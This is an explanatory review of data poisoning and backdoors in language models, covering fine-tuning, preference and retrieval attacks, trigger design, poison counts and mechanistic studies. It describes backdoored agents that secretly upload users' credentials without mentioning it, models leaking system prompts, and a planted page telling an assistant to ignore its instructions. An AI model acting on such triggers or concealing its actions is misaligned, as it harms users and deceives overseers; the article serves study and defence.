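# Data poisoning and backdoors in language models through fine-tuning, feedback and retrieval

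## What is a backdoor, and where can an attacker's data enter?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters data that a machine-learning system learns from or retrieves, so that the system behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger may be a phrase, a topic, a date or the input's length. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger appears, such as writing insecure code or complying with a request it would normally refuse.

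Poisoning doesn't always leave a backdoor. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that kept learning from its conversations. Users poisoned it within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. The harm was visible without any secret phrase to trigger it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), call Tay the first real-world example of poisoning. They also cite campaigns against Gmail's spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. They note that such attacks are hard to mount because the attacker needs some control over training. All three systems, however, kept updating on data from the public.

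### How a language model takes in text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and fragments of words. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it scraped from the public web. The model gains most of its knowledge and ability at this stage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of an existing model on example prompts and answers. The datasets are much smaller than those used in pretraining, and people choose or write the answers to show how an assistant should respond.

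In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person or model judges which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgments, called preference data, to train a reward model that scores answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) involves no training at all. When a question arrives, the system fetches documents from a searchable collection, the retrieval index, and the model answers with their help. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, write this as two steps. Encoders turn the question Q and each document T into lists of numbers, and the software scores every document by similarity:

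score(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

The k highest-scoring documents then go into the model's prompt next to the question.

Training loss and perplexity recur throughout the subject. Training loss is the measure of prediction error that training reduces. It is usually the average of −ln p over a stretch of tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 0.69 + 1.39 + 1.39) / 4, or about 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.8, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

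Perplexity can also show whether an attack has worked. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that made models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. It took only 250 poisoned documents to plant the backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a sign of success.

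### The formal definition

Let C be the clean data, a set of pairs (x, y) in which x is an input and y the answer an honest developer would want. The attacker takes some inputs, applies a trigger function τ that puts the trigger into each of them, and pairs the results with answers that show the target behaviour. These pairs are the poison set:

S = {(τ(x), y_target)}

The victim trains on C ∪ S, the two sets together, and training looks for the model M that minimises

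Σ_C loss(M(x), y) + Σ_S loss(M(τ(x)), y_target).

The attacker does not have to change the training procedure. The inputs in S carry the trigger and the inputs in C almost never do, so a sufficiently flexible model can make both sums small by giving normal answers to ordinary inputs and the target answer to triggered ones. If the trigger were a very common word, C would contain many normal answers to triggered inputs, and reducing one sum would tend to increase the other. This is one reason to expect rare triggers. Vassilev and colleagues give another reason in their glossary: a trigger that appeared in everyday use would degrade the system and make its users suspicious.

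The poison count is the number of examples in S. The poisoning rate is their share of all the data, |S| / (|C| + |S|), so 50 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 give a rate of 0.5%.

A trigger can be an inserted string or a broader property of the text. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish concrete triggers, such as a fixed string of letters, from meta-triggers, such as a sentence structure or writing style. They also allow the trigger function τ to leave the input unchanged. In that case, the attacker picks inputs that already share some property, such as all questions about a certain politician, and alters only the answers.

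The choice of trigger affects who sets off the backdoor. Ordinary users will raise a topic by themselves, but somebody has to type a secret phrase. Writing about classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test inputs. This description is right for a secret phrase but too strong for a topic.

The same scheme applies to preference data, except that the attacker poisons the judgement in a record by marking the worse answer as the better one when the trigger is present. A planted document is one that an attacker places in the index a retrieval system searches. It never enters C ∪ S, and the model is not trained on it.

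### Measuring a backdoor

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed needs a model that misbehaves on cue and otherwise seems normal. Three percentages capture this:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour occurs.
- Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but different phrase on which the model behaves normally.

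In a hypothetical example, a furniture shop's assistant has a backdoor that makes it answer in German whenever a customer mentions the "north harbour branch". A tester who knows this writes 50 questions in English, each in three versions: plain, with the trigger, and with "south harbour branch" in place of the trigger.

| Version of the question | Answers in German | Answers in English | Measure |
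|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 46 | 4 | ASR = 46/50 = 92% |
| Plain | 1 | 49 | Clean accuracy = 49/50 = 98% |
| With the near-trigger | 9 | 41 | Near-trigger accuracy = 41/50 = 82% |

The backdoor is strong and almost invisible on plain questions. Nine near-misses also set it off, so the model has apparently learned something broader than the exact phrase, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would be slightly more likely to find it by accident. One plain question also got a German answer, which is a reason to run the same prompts through an unpoisoned model. If that model also sometimes answers in German, part of the 92% is not due to the attack.

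These measures need adapting to the task. Normal behaviour is easy to count when the model sorts reviews into positive and negative but much harder when it writes summaries, so Fendley and colleagues replace clean accuracy with whatever performance measure suits the task. For planted documents, Lu and colleagues count success over a list of target questions chosen in advance. A question counts only if the system retrieves the planted text and the model adopts its claim.

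### Three routes

Pretraining data is open to attack as well, but three later points of entry need far less reach than the whole web.

| Route | What the attacker must control | Do the weights change? | How long the effect lasts | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Some of the prompts and answers used for SFT | Yes | As long as the model stays in use, unless later training wears it away | People who use the fine-tuned model or rely on its output |
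| Manipulated preference feedback | Some of the comparisons, or the people who make them | Yes: the reward model's first, then the language model's | The same, once the language model has learned it | Users of the language model, who never see the reward model |
| Planted documents | Write access to something the index takes in | No | As long as the document stays in the index and ranks high enough | Users who ask a question that brings the document up |

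Some of these routes are easier for an attacker to access than others. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers deliberately gather instruction and preference data from many people. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but concede that the feasibility of this has been studied less than that of tampering with the public web.

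The same text can also reach a model through either training or retrieval. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, describes how the Russian-linked Pravda Network places manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. According to the memo, developers could later scrape this content into training data, or a retrieval system could fetch it. Neither would by itself be a backdoor.

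### Customer, contributor, publisher

Studies of "poisoned fine-tuning" often assume quite different attackers. One is a customer who poisons a model they order. Several companies will train a model on a file of examples that a customer uploads, then host the result. This attacker writes the entire file, so they can choose any poisoning rate. They must deceive the provider, which sees the data and runs the training but does not know the trigger. The attack harms the people the customer exposes to the model, or outsiders if the trigger unlocks help with something dangerous.

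A contributor, by contrast, slips examples into a dataset that someone else assembles and trains on, so the trainer is a victim too. The contributor controls a small part of the data and may know little about the rest, or about training settings such as the number of passes over the data. But Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the attacker test the attack beforehand.

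The third attacker is a publisher who releases a tampered model or a tampered adapter (a small file of extra weights that users load on top of a model they already have). The publisher controls the whole training process and can also edit the weights directly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such editing method, BadEdit, which needs only about 15 samples. People who download the model or adapter cannot screen the poisoned data because they never receive it.

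Fendley and colleagues use the standard terms: "data poisoning" when the victim trains on the attacker's data, which fits the contributor, and "model poisoning" when the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over a finished model, which fits the publisher. Neither term quite fits the customer, who supplies all the data while the provider does the training. Vassilev and colleagues count public fine-tuning interfaces as a form of control over the model, whereas Li and colleagues give them a separate category. A separate category seems better for judging evidence, because an attack that works when a customer writes the entire training file is weak evidence about what a contributor could do with forty records in a million.

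Li and colleagues also distinguish backdoors from safety alignment drift, in which fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals in general, without any trigger. In their experiments, even fine-tuning on purely benign examples sometimes had this effect. An ordinary safety test has a fair chance of exposing drift because the change is present on every run, while it can reveal a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger.

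### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In the NIST taxonomy, a jailbreak is an attack by the system's own user, who words a request to get around the restrictions on the model's output. Prompt injection exploits the way applications combine untrusted text with instructions from someone more trusted, such as the application's designer. The injection is direct if the user supplies the untrusted text, and indirect if a third party hides it in a web page, email or document that the system will read.

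Both kinds of attack work on a model that nobody has tampered with. To create a backdoor, an attacker must first alter the training data or the weights, but the input that triggers it can then look entirely innocent. A backdoor may still serve the same purpose as the other attacks. If a trigger makes a model comply with any harmful request, it acts as what Vassilev and colleagues call a universal jailbreak.

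Researchers disagree about how to classify attacks that plant documents for a system to read. Vassilev and colleagues place PoisonedRAG, which plants documents to obtain chosen answers to chosen questions, under indirect prompt injection because the attacker controls a resource that the system reads. Their glossary limits "data poisoning" to training data. Lu and colleagues prefer the term "knowledge poisoning" and distinguish it from prompt injection because their documents contain false statements and no commands.

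A planted false claim and a planted command are distinct at the extremes. Suppose the furniture shop accepts returns for 30 days. One planted page might state that the limit is now seven days, while another might order the assistant to ignore its instructions and refuse all returns. A filter that strips commands out of retrieved text would stop only the second page. However, a page reading "staff must now quote the seven-day limit" is both a claim and a command, and the model receives documents and instructions through the same channel, with no firm boundary between them.

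A planted document resembles a backdoor because the target question acts as a trigger and the system behaves as usual on other questions. It is not quite a backdoor, though, because the triggered behavior depends on the document in the index rather than on a change to the model. Deleting the document ends the effect, and inspecting the model's weights would not reveal the attack because the attacker never changed them.

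## How do poisoned fine-tuning examples install a trigger?

A model learns a conditional rule from poisoned examples through gradient descent, the same process that teaches it everything else. For each batch of examples during fine-tuning, software computes the training loss and its gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. The software then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Gradient descent treats poisoned and clean examples alike, so if some feature of the prompts reliably predicts an odd answer, training will tend to teach the model to give that answer when the feature is present.

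### A worked case: refusing one year

Suppose the furniture shop fine-tunes its assistant on 1,000 question-answer pairs, 50 of which come from an attacker. Each of the attacker's questions includes the year 1987, and each answer is a polite refusal. The other 950 questions don't include 1987 and have normal answers.

A drastically simplified model is enough to show what happens. Let its score for refusing be

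s = b + w·t

where t is 1 if the prompt states 1987 and 0 if it doesn't. The number b is the model's general tendency to refuse, and w is the extra push that 1987 provides. The probability of a refusal is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). At the start b = −3.9 and w = 0, so the model refuses 2% of prompts whatever year they state.

For this model, the derivative of the loss with respect to s is p − 1 when the training answer is a refusal and p when it is a normal answer. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so averaged over the 1,000 examples the first step pushes the two numbers as follows:

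- push on b: 0.05 × 0.98 − 0.95 × 0.02 = +0.030
- push on w: 0.05 × 0.98 = +0.049

Both numbers rise at first, so the model becomes slightly more likely to refuse any prompt. The 950 clean examples counteract the rise in b, but nothing in the data counteracts the rise in w. As w grows, the model predicts the poisoned answers better, so the poisoned examples raise b less and the clean examples bring it back down. Training ends with b strongly negative and w strongly positive, so the model refuses when the prompt contains 1987 and otherwise answers normally.

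The clean examples also determine how precise the trigger is. Every prompt that contains 1987 also contains a year, so if no clean prompt contains a year, the features "1987" and "any year" always occur together, receive identical updates and grow equally. If b ends at −4 and each feature has a weight of 5, a prompt with 1987 scores 6 and has a 99.8% chance of refusal, but a prompt with 1986 scores 1 and still has a 73% chance. Clean prompts that contain other years and get normal answers would lower the "any year" weight, so that refusal depends mainly on "1987". With a weight of 0 for "any year" and 10 for "1987", the chance of refusing a 1986 prompt falls to 2%.

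A real language model has to build its features from tokens instead of starting with a list of them. But its final layer also produces a score for every possible next token, and the derivative of the loss with respect to those scores has the same form.

*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) connects backdoors to shortcut learning, the tendency of models to rely on simple cues that happen to predict the right answer. Models trained on clean but biased code datasets can pick up such cues without any attacker, and the cues then work like triggers.

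It is hard to predict how broad a rule a model will learn. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger was a citation of a numbered section in an internet standard. The researchers tested 42 prefixes, including citations of other standards and small alterations of the original, and the results suggested that the model had learned a narrower rule than they expected. They had thought it would learn to recognise any technical authority followed by a section number, since this seemed more compact than memorising eight particular tokens.

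Changing the training objective can also confine a behaviour to its trigger. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes fine-tuning Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. Every conversation had a trigger in the system message, the standing instructions that precede the user's first message. The researchers added a term to the training objective that confined the bad advice to conversations with the trigger. Someone who publishes a model can use this method, but someone who only contributes training data cannot, because they don't control the training objective.

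### Fixed strings, topics and styles

The simplest trigger is a fixed string. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example in which users ask for the capital of a country and suggest an answer. The model normally corrects a wrong suggestion, but agrees with it when a short, meaningless phrase precedes the question. The attack success rate is close to 100%, and clean accuracy is about 88%, the same as before the poisoning.

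Experiments on topic or date triggers sometimes test only a fixed string rather than the broader concept. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack with several older ones. The older "topic" attack puts the words "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of each prompt, and the "date" attack puts "Current year: 2024" there. In both cases the model could learn just the string. To show that the model had learned the topic, a test would have to bring up OpenAI in other words.

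Style is a better example of a trigger with no fixed wording. Liu and colleagues rewrote instructions in an emotional tone, such as a hostile or submissive one, while keeping the task the same. They poisoned 1% of the data, or 364 instructions in their main dataset. ASR was above 98.25% on the four main models, and normal performance hardly changed in most tests. The researchers also made versions with the emotion removed to rule out individual words as the cause.

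Their measurements suggest why a model can learn such a diffuse trigger so easily. In Llama 2, emotional prompts already produced clearly different internal activity from neutral prompts with the same meaning. When the researchers removed the emotion, the activity moved back towards that of the neutral prompts. The model therefore had a feature for emotional tone from the start, and fine-tuning only had to connect it to an answer.

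Models that act as agents, using software tools to carry out tasks, receive further information that an attacker could use as triggers. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) lists location, network address, language and level of formality as triggers. Its software can combine any of them with any target behaviour. The mathematics of the worked case would likewise be the same if t stood for a location and the odd answer were something other than a refusal.

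### Input length as a trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as a trigger, which shows that a trigger need not be anything in the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Designers also supply each token's position, because otherwise a transformer could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The length of a prompt therefore affects the model's computation, and fine-tuning can attach a behaviour to that length.

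The researchers tried three conditions: a length above a threshold, a length within a range, and one exact length. Their basic task was sorting news stories by topic, with one fixed topic as the target answer. On the four models they tested, ASR was above 96% for all three conditions. As few as 90 poisoned examples produced an average ASR of 91%, though results varied considerably between runs. In one comparison, an unpoisoned Gemma model already chose the target topic for 25% of the inputs, so the backdoor doesn't account for all of the 91%.

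Two of their experiments support the worked case. In the first, they added normal examples that met the length condition and so contradicted the poison. With 100 such examples, ASR fell to 78% for the exact-length trigger but still reached 95% for the threshold trigger. A small number of contradictory examples can weaken an exact-length trigger because it covers only one length, while the poison for a threshold covers many.

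In the second, they tested inputs that almost matched the trigger. A backdoor for one exact length sometimes also fired on inputs one token longer or shorter. The numbers that encode neighbouring positions are very similar, so the model tends to learn a gradual change around the trigger length instead of a sharp cutoff. Adding more normal examples near the cutoff made it sharper but also lowered the attack success rate on some inputs that should have set off the backdoor.

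A model can also learn a strong trigger feature and neglect a weak one. The researchers tried to build a backdoor that needed both a rare word and a long input. With ordinary sampling, the model relied too much on the word and also misbehaved on short inputs. It learned to require both conditions only after the researchers gave extra weight to normal examples near the length threshold.

Wen and colleagues then tested which aspect of length triggered the backdoor by giving a poisoned model short inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and changing only the position numbers. When they added the same amount to every position, the model gave the target answer 24% of the time, the natural rate for that topic. Doubling the distance between positions raised the rate to 82%, and tripling it raised the rate to 100%. Adding empty padding that the model was set to ignore had no effect. The trigger was therefore the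 spread of positions among the tokens the model attended to.

Length matters as a trigger because users can set off the backdoor just by continuing to talk. In another test, which used simulated conversations, the target behaviour was an unrequested command to email out the conversation so far. It appeared in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 78% of those above 700. The last group contained only 32 trials, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept.

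### Behaviour that the training data never shows

Unlike the attacks described so far, an inductive backdoor uses poisoned examples that contain neither the trigger nor the target behaviour. The model arrives at both by generalising. Betley, Cocola and colleagues introduced the idea in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the later films. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the Terminator's malevolent goals from that film. The training data had included neither 1984 nor those goals. The model already knew the films from pretraining, and fine-tuning had pushed it towards the character.

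An attacker has less control over this kind of backdoor. The model must already have learned the link between the trigger and the behaviour, so an arbitrary code word would not work. The model may also generalise in ways the attacker did not foresee.

In an intermediate case, the data contains the trigger but not the harmful behaviour. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned models on requests they would normally refuse. Each request ended with a one-word trigger, and the response was only "Sure". When the researchers added the trigger to new harmful requests, some Llama models output "Sure" and then answered the request, with attack success rates as high as about 80%, while GPT-3.5 output only "Sure".

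The difference makes sense if the attack has two steps. First, the poisoned examples teach the model that "Sure" is a likely response to the trigger. Then the model continues from "Sure" as its earlier training taught it to. In training text, agreement usually precedes an answer, so a model whose refusals depend heavily on the first word or two will go on to comply. GPT-3.5 evidently learned to say "Sure" after the trigger, but this did not lead it to comply. Tan and colleagues also included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. These served the same purpose as the clean prompts about other years in the worked case.

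In MetaBackdoor, Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system message whenever the input was long enough, with poisoned data that contained ten common system messages. The model also revealed system messages it had not been trained on, including random strings of letters and digits. It had learned to copy whatever system message was in its context.

### SilentCall: an agent that hides what it does

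In *SilentCall*, the most detailed recent experiment on fine-tuning, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent steal a user's credentials once the date in its system message reached 2026. The agent can run commands on the user's computer. The attacker in the scenario is a publisher.

The researchers had other language models write about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant does software work by making tool calls. A tool call is a structured command that a program outside the model carries out. Each conversation then became a pair:

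1. The benign copy has a system date between 2018 and 2025. The assistant makes the tool call the user needs, reads the result and replies.
2. The poisoned copy has a system date in 2026. The assistant makes the same call plus another that uploads the user's credentials to outside storage. The result of the upload follows, and then the same reply as in the benign copy.

Up to the first tool call, the copies are identical except for the date. The user's request and the topic are the same in both, so only the date can predict the extra call. In terms of the worked case, this is close to an ideal set of clean examples.

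The team fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 3,181 such pairs and trained a control model of each size on the benign copies alone. They tested every model on 1,000 new conversations with the trigger and 1,000 without it.

| Model | Training | Correct tool call without the trigger | Extra call with the trigger (ASR) | Extra call without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 57.3% | 0% | 0% |
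| Qwen3-4B | Benign copies only | 87.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Benign and poisoned copies | 88.0% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Benign copies only | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Benign and poisoned copies | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |

The control models show that the attack came from the poisoned copies, not from the base model or the training method. The poisoned models were also at least as good at ordinary tool use as the controls. When the backdoor fired, the model also made the user's legitimate call at least 95% of the time.

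None of the poisoned models mentioned the upload in these tests, even though the fine-tuning included no reward for secrecy. But when the researchers showed the original model the same extra call and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

The model did not mention the upload because the researchers had copied the reply in each poisoned conversation from the benign version, in which no upload took place. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token of the assistant's text, and in these examples a report of the upload never comes next. Each example therefore lowered the probability that the model would mention the upload, through the same training that taught it to make the upload call.

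Pallakonda and colleagues then tried a second phase of reinforcement learning, which gave full reward for a single hidden upload and half reward if the reply mentioned it. This barely changed the attack success rate, and it could not improve concealment because the models already never mentioned the upload. Their silence before this phase is good evidence that imitation is enough to produce concealment, but it gives no reason to think that the model had a goal of deceiving anyone.

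The experiment covers only one family of small models, one trigger and one malicious command. Half of the training conversations were poisoned, far more than the 1% in Liu and colleagues' work and a share that a contributor could hardly reach. The researchers also varied the number of benign and poisoned examples separately, and found that the backdoor activated in ordinary use without the trigger when poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones.

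It is also unclear whether the models learned to respond only to 2026 or to later years as well. The researchers describe an attack that begins once the date reaches a chosen year, but every triggered conversation in training and testing was set in 2026. Only a test with later years would show which trigger the models learned.

### Inside a triggered model

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a trigger works inside a language model. It examines Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French. The paper traces this switch through the model's 32 layers.

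They used a method called activation patching. The researchers ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in place of the trigger tokens. They then copied the activity of one component from the first run into the second and measured how much of the preference for French came back. If a good deal came back, that component carried part of the signal. The results fell into three phases:

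1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the three words into a signal at the last token of the input. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect.
2. The signal passes through the middle layers in a form that does not look like French. The researchers had trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise French from the model's internal activity. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but through much of the middle and later part of the network they classified the triggered text as English.
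3. In the last layer, a block that processes each token separately turns the signal into higher scores for French words. This block accounted for about 62% of the effect.

The signal that switched the model to French passed through the position of the last token. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the activity there, at any layer, the switch stopped, but the model sometimes produced nonsense as well. They describe the hidden signal as orthogonal to the model's normal direction for French, but acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in the layers where the signal is best hidden. The failure of the probes is therefore better established than the claim of orthogonality.

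The circuit also responded to the three trigger words in almost any order, not just the order the model's developers had planted. Five of the six possible orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the fragments inside the words broke the trigger in most cases.

The trigger probably relies largely on components the model already had. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for natural output language, in Gaperon models of three sizes. The reported overlap scores, from 0.18 to 0.43, correspond to three to six shared heads. A model that already produces French well only needs to learn to connect the trigger to that ability. A second trigger, for German, gave inconsistent results in the 8-billion-parameter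 model, which had seen very little German.

All of this concerns a backdoor from pretraining, and Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that fine-tuned backdoors work the same way. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned backdoors also reuse what the model already has. In the MetaBackdoor experiments, a simple classifier could tell long inputs from short ones in the early layers of both clean and poisoned models. In the last layers, the distinction became somewhat harder to detect in the clean model but stayed perfectly clear in the poisoned one. Fine-tuning had kept a signal that the model would otherwise have partly discarded.

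Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that very different backdoors share a mechanism. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's activity down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. In Qwen3-8B they found five features that changed markedly in at least two of three different backdoors. Suppressing one of the five cut the attack success rate by 96% for another backdoor, which made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and by 79% for one that made the model give bad advice to users in a particular country.

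Their figures suggest that the backdoors share some parts, more than that a single mechanism controls them all. Suppressing that same feature reduced the attack success rate by only 8% for one of the backdoors they had used to find it. Amplifying another feature could produce the wrong sentiment judgements, but suppressing it did not prevent them. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which used the same tool to study Gaperon, found that some features tracked the presence of the trigger almost perfectly but were a poor guide to what caused the model to switch languages.

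### Why backdoors are easy to learn

Two theoretical papers from 2026 study how much poisoned data an attacker needs and how conspicuous the trigger must be. Both use models simple enough to solve by hand, in which each input is a list of numbers and the trigger adds a fixed pattern to it. The trigger's strength, α, is the size of that pattern. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) defines the poison share, π, as the fraction of examples in one class that the attacker alters and relabels.

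They compare two kinds of learner. The first is a linear classifier, which can only put weights on features it already has. Poisoning tilts its weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to π·α. An input with the trigger is shifted by α in the same direction, so the backdoor's total effect grows as π·α². To keep the effect constant while reducing the poison, an attacker needs

α ∝ π^(−1/2).

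The second learner has one additional unit, which squares a feature of the input and can adapt that feature to the data. When it lines up with the trigger, the effect grows as π·α⁴, and the requirement becomes

α ∝ π^(−1/4).

If the attacker cuts the poison share π by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to work on the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong to work on the learner that adapts its features. Both lose negligible clean accuracy when π is small. On this account, the ability to form new features, which makes neural networks useful, also lets them detect a faint trigger from a few examples.

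The result assumes that the clean data consists of two bell-shaped clouds of points with the same spread, that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between them, and that the learner minimises squared error over unlimited data. It also assumes that the learner's adaptable feature matches the trigger, instead of deriving this from training. Experiments on neural networks trained on small image datasets showed a similar gap between fixed and adaptable features, but no language models were tested.

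Seddik and Seddik present their theory as consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that a roughly constant number of poisoned documents is enough to install a trigger in models of very different sizes, but the two agree only loosely. The theory treats poisoned examples as a share of an unlimited dataset, so it doesn't give a number of examples. It also requires a stronger trigger as that share falls, whereas Souly and colleagues did not have to strengthen theirs.

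Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, come to a result that at first seems to contradict this one. They found that making the trigger stronger in training helps the attacker only up to a point, after which ASR declines. In the simplest version of their theory, the weight that the model gives to the trigger is

Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data and the poison share. The weight rises at first, peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls towards zero.

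A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples too easy to classify. Even a tiny weight on the pattern is enough to classify them correctly, so training does little to increase that weight. The weight is then too small when the attacker has to use a weaker trigger on the finished model, such as a sticker of limited size on a road sign. Clean accuracy improves as the training trigger gets stronger, because the easy poisoned examples interfere less with the rest of what the model learns.

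The two results are compatible because the studies vary trigger strength differently. Seddik and Seddik use the same strength in training and in the attack, while Flynn and colleagues vary it in training and keep it constant in the attack. Flynn and colleagues assume linear models with a penalty on large weights, normally distributed clusters of data, and a trigger almost unrelated to the difference between the classes. Their main results also assume that the number of features is comparable to the number of examples. They saw the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with 5% of the data poisoned.

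Neither theory applies directly to text. A code phrase is either in a prompt or not, and it usually has the same form in training and in use, so the mismatch that makes strong triggers backfire need not arise. Emotional tone fits the theories better because it comes in degrees. If Flynn and colleagues' result extends to language models, a backdoor trained only on furious prompts might activate less reliably on mildly irritated ones, which would be fairly easy to test.

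## How many poisoned examples does a backdoor need?

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining data expressed the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the dataset. A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues use as their point of comparison, planted backdoors by poisoning 0.1% of the data. Developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens for each parameter (each adjustable weight) in the model. If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data, the amount of poisoned text needed grows in proportion to the model's size, and the largest models are the hardest to poison.

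Souly and colleagues proposed instead that the attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The two assumptions give very different pictures:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Documents needed at a 0.1% rate | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
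| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents, roughly 620 times as many as 250.

### Seventy-two models

To find out which assumption holds, the researchers trained models of all four sizes from scratch on the amounts of text in the table. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, for eight combinations of model and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated every run with three random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. This gives 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 models.

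The poisoned documents carried the gibberish backdoor. With 250 or 500 of them, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, far above the success threshold of 50. With 100, the attack failed. This backdoor therefore needs between 100 and 250 documents, but the researchers tested no counts in between.

The backdoor also became effective at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, most clearly in the runs with 500 poisoned documents. By then, every model had processed about the same number of poisoned documents, but the largest had processed over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model.

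Because gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, the team also tested a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. ASR again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. They also poisoned versions of Pythia from three points in its original training, holding the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) constant. The latest version had been trained on about four times as much clean text as the earliest, but all three reached a high ASR after four batches containing only poisoned samples.

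The number of poisoned samples the model needed rose somewhat when they filled a large part of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and a batch produces only one update however many poisoned samples it contains. This should matter little to a real attacker, because poisoned pages scattered across a web-sized dataset would rarely share a batch.

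### The same pattern in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, the researchers used a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger follows them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) barely changed with dataset size. The backdoor was also precise. In one model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, ASR was 96%, clean accuracy was 100% and near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

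The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface, and ASR again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The harmful-compliance backdoor needed more examples than in Llama, and the researchers could not tell why because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models. For a backdoor that switches the answer to German, ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those poisoned examples made up 5–9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

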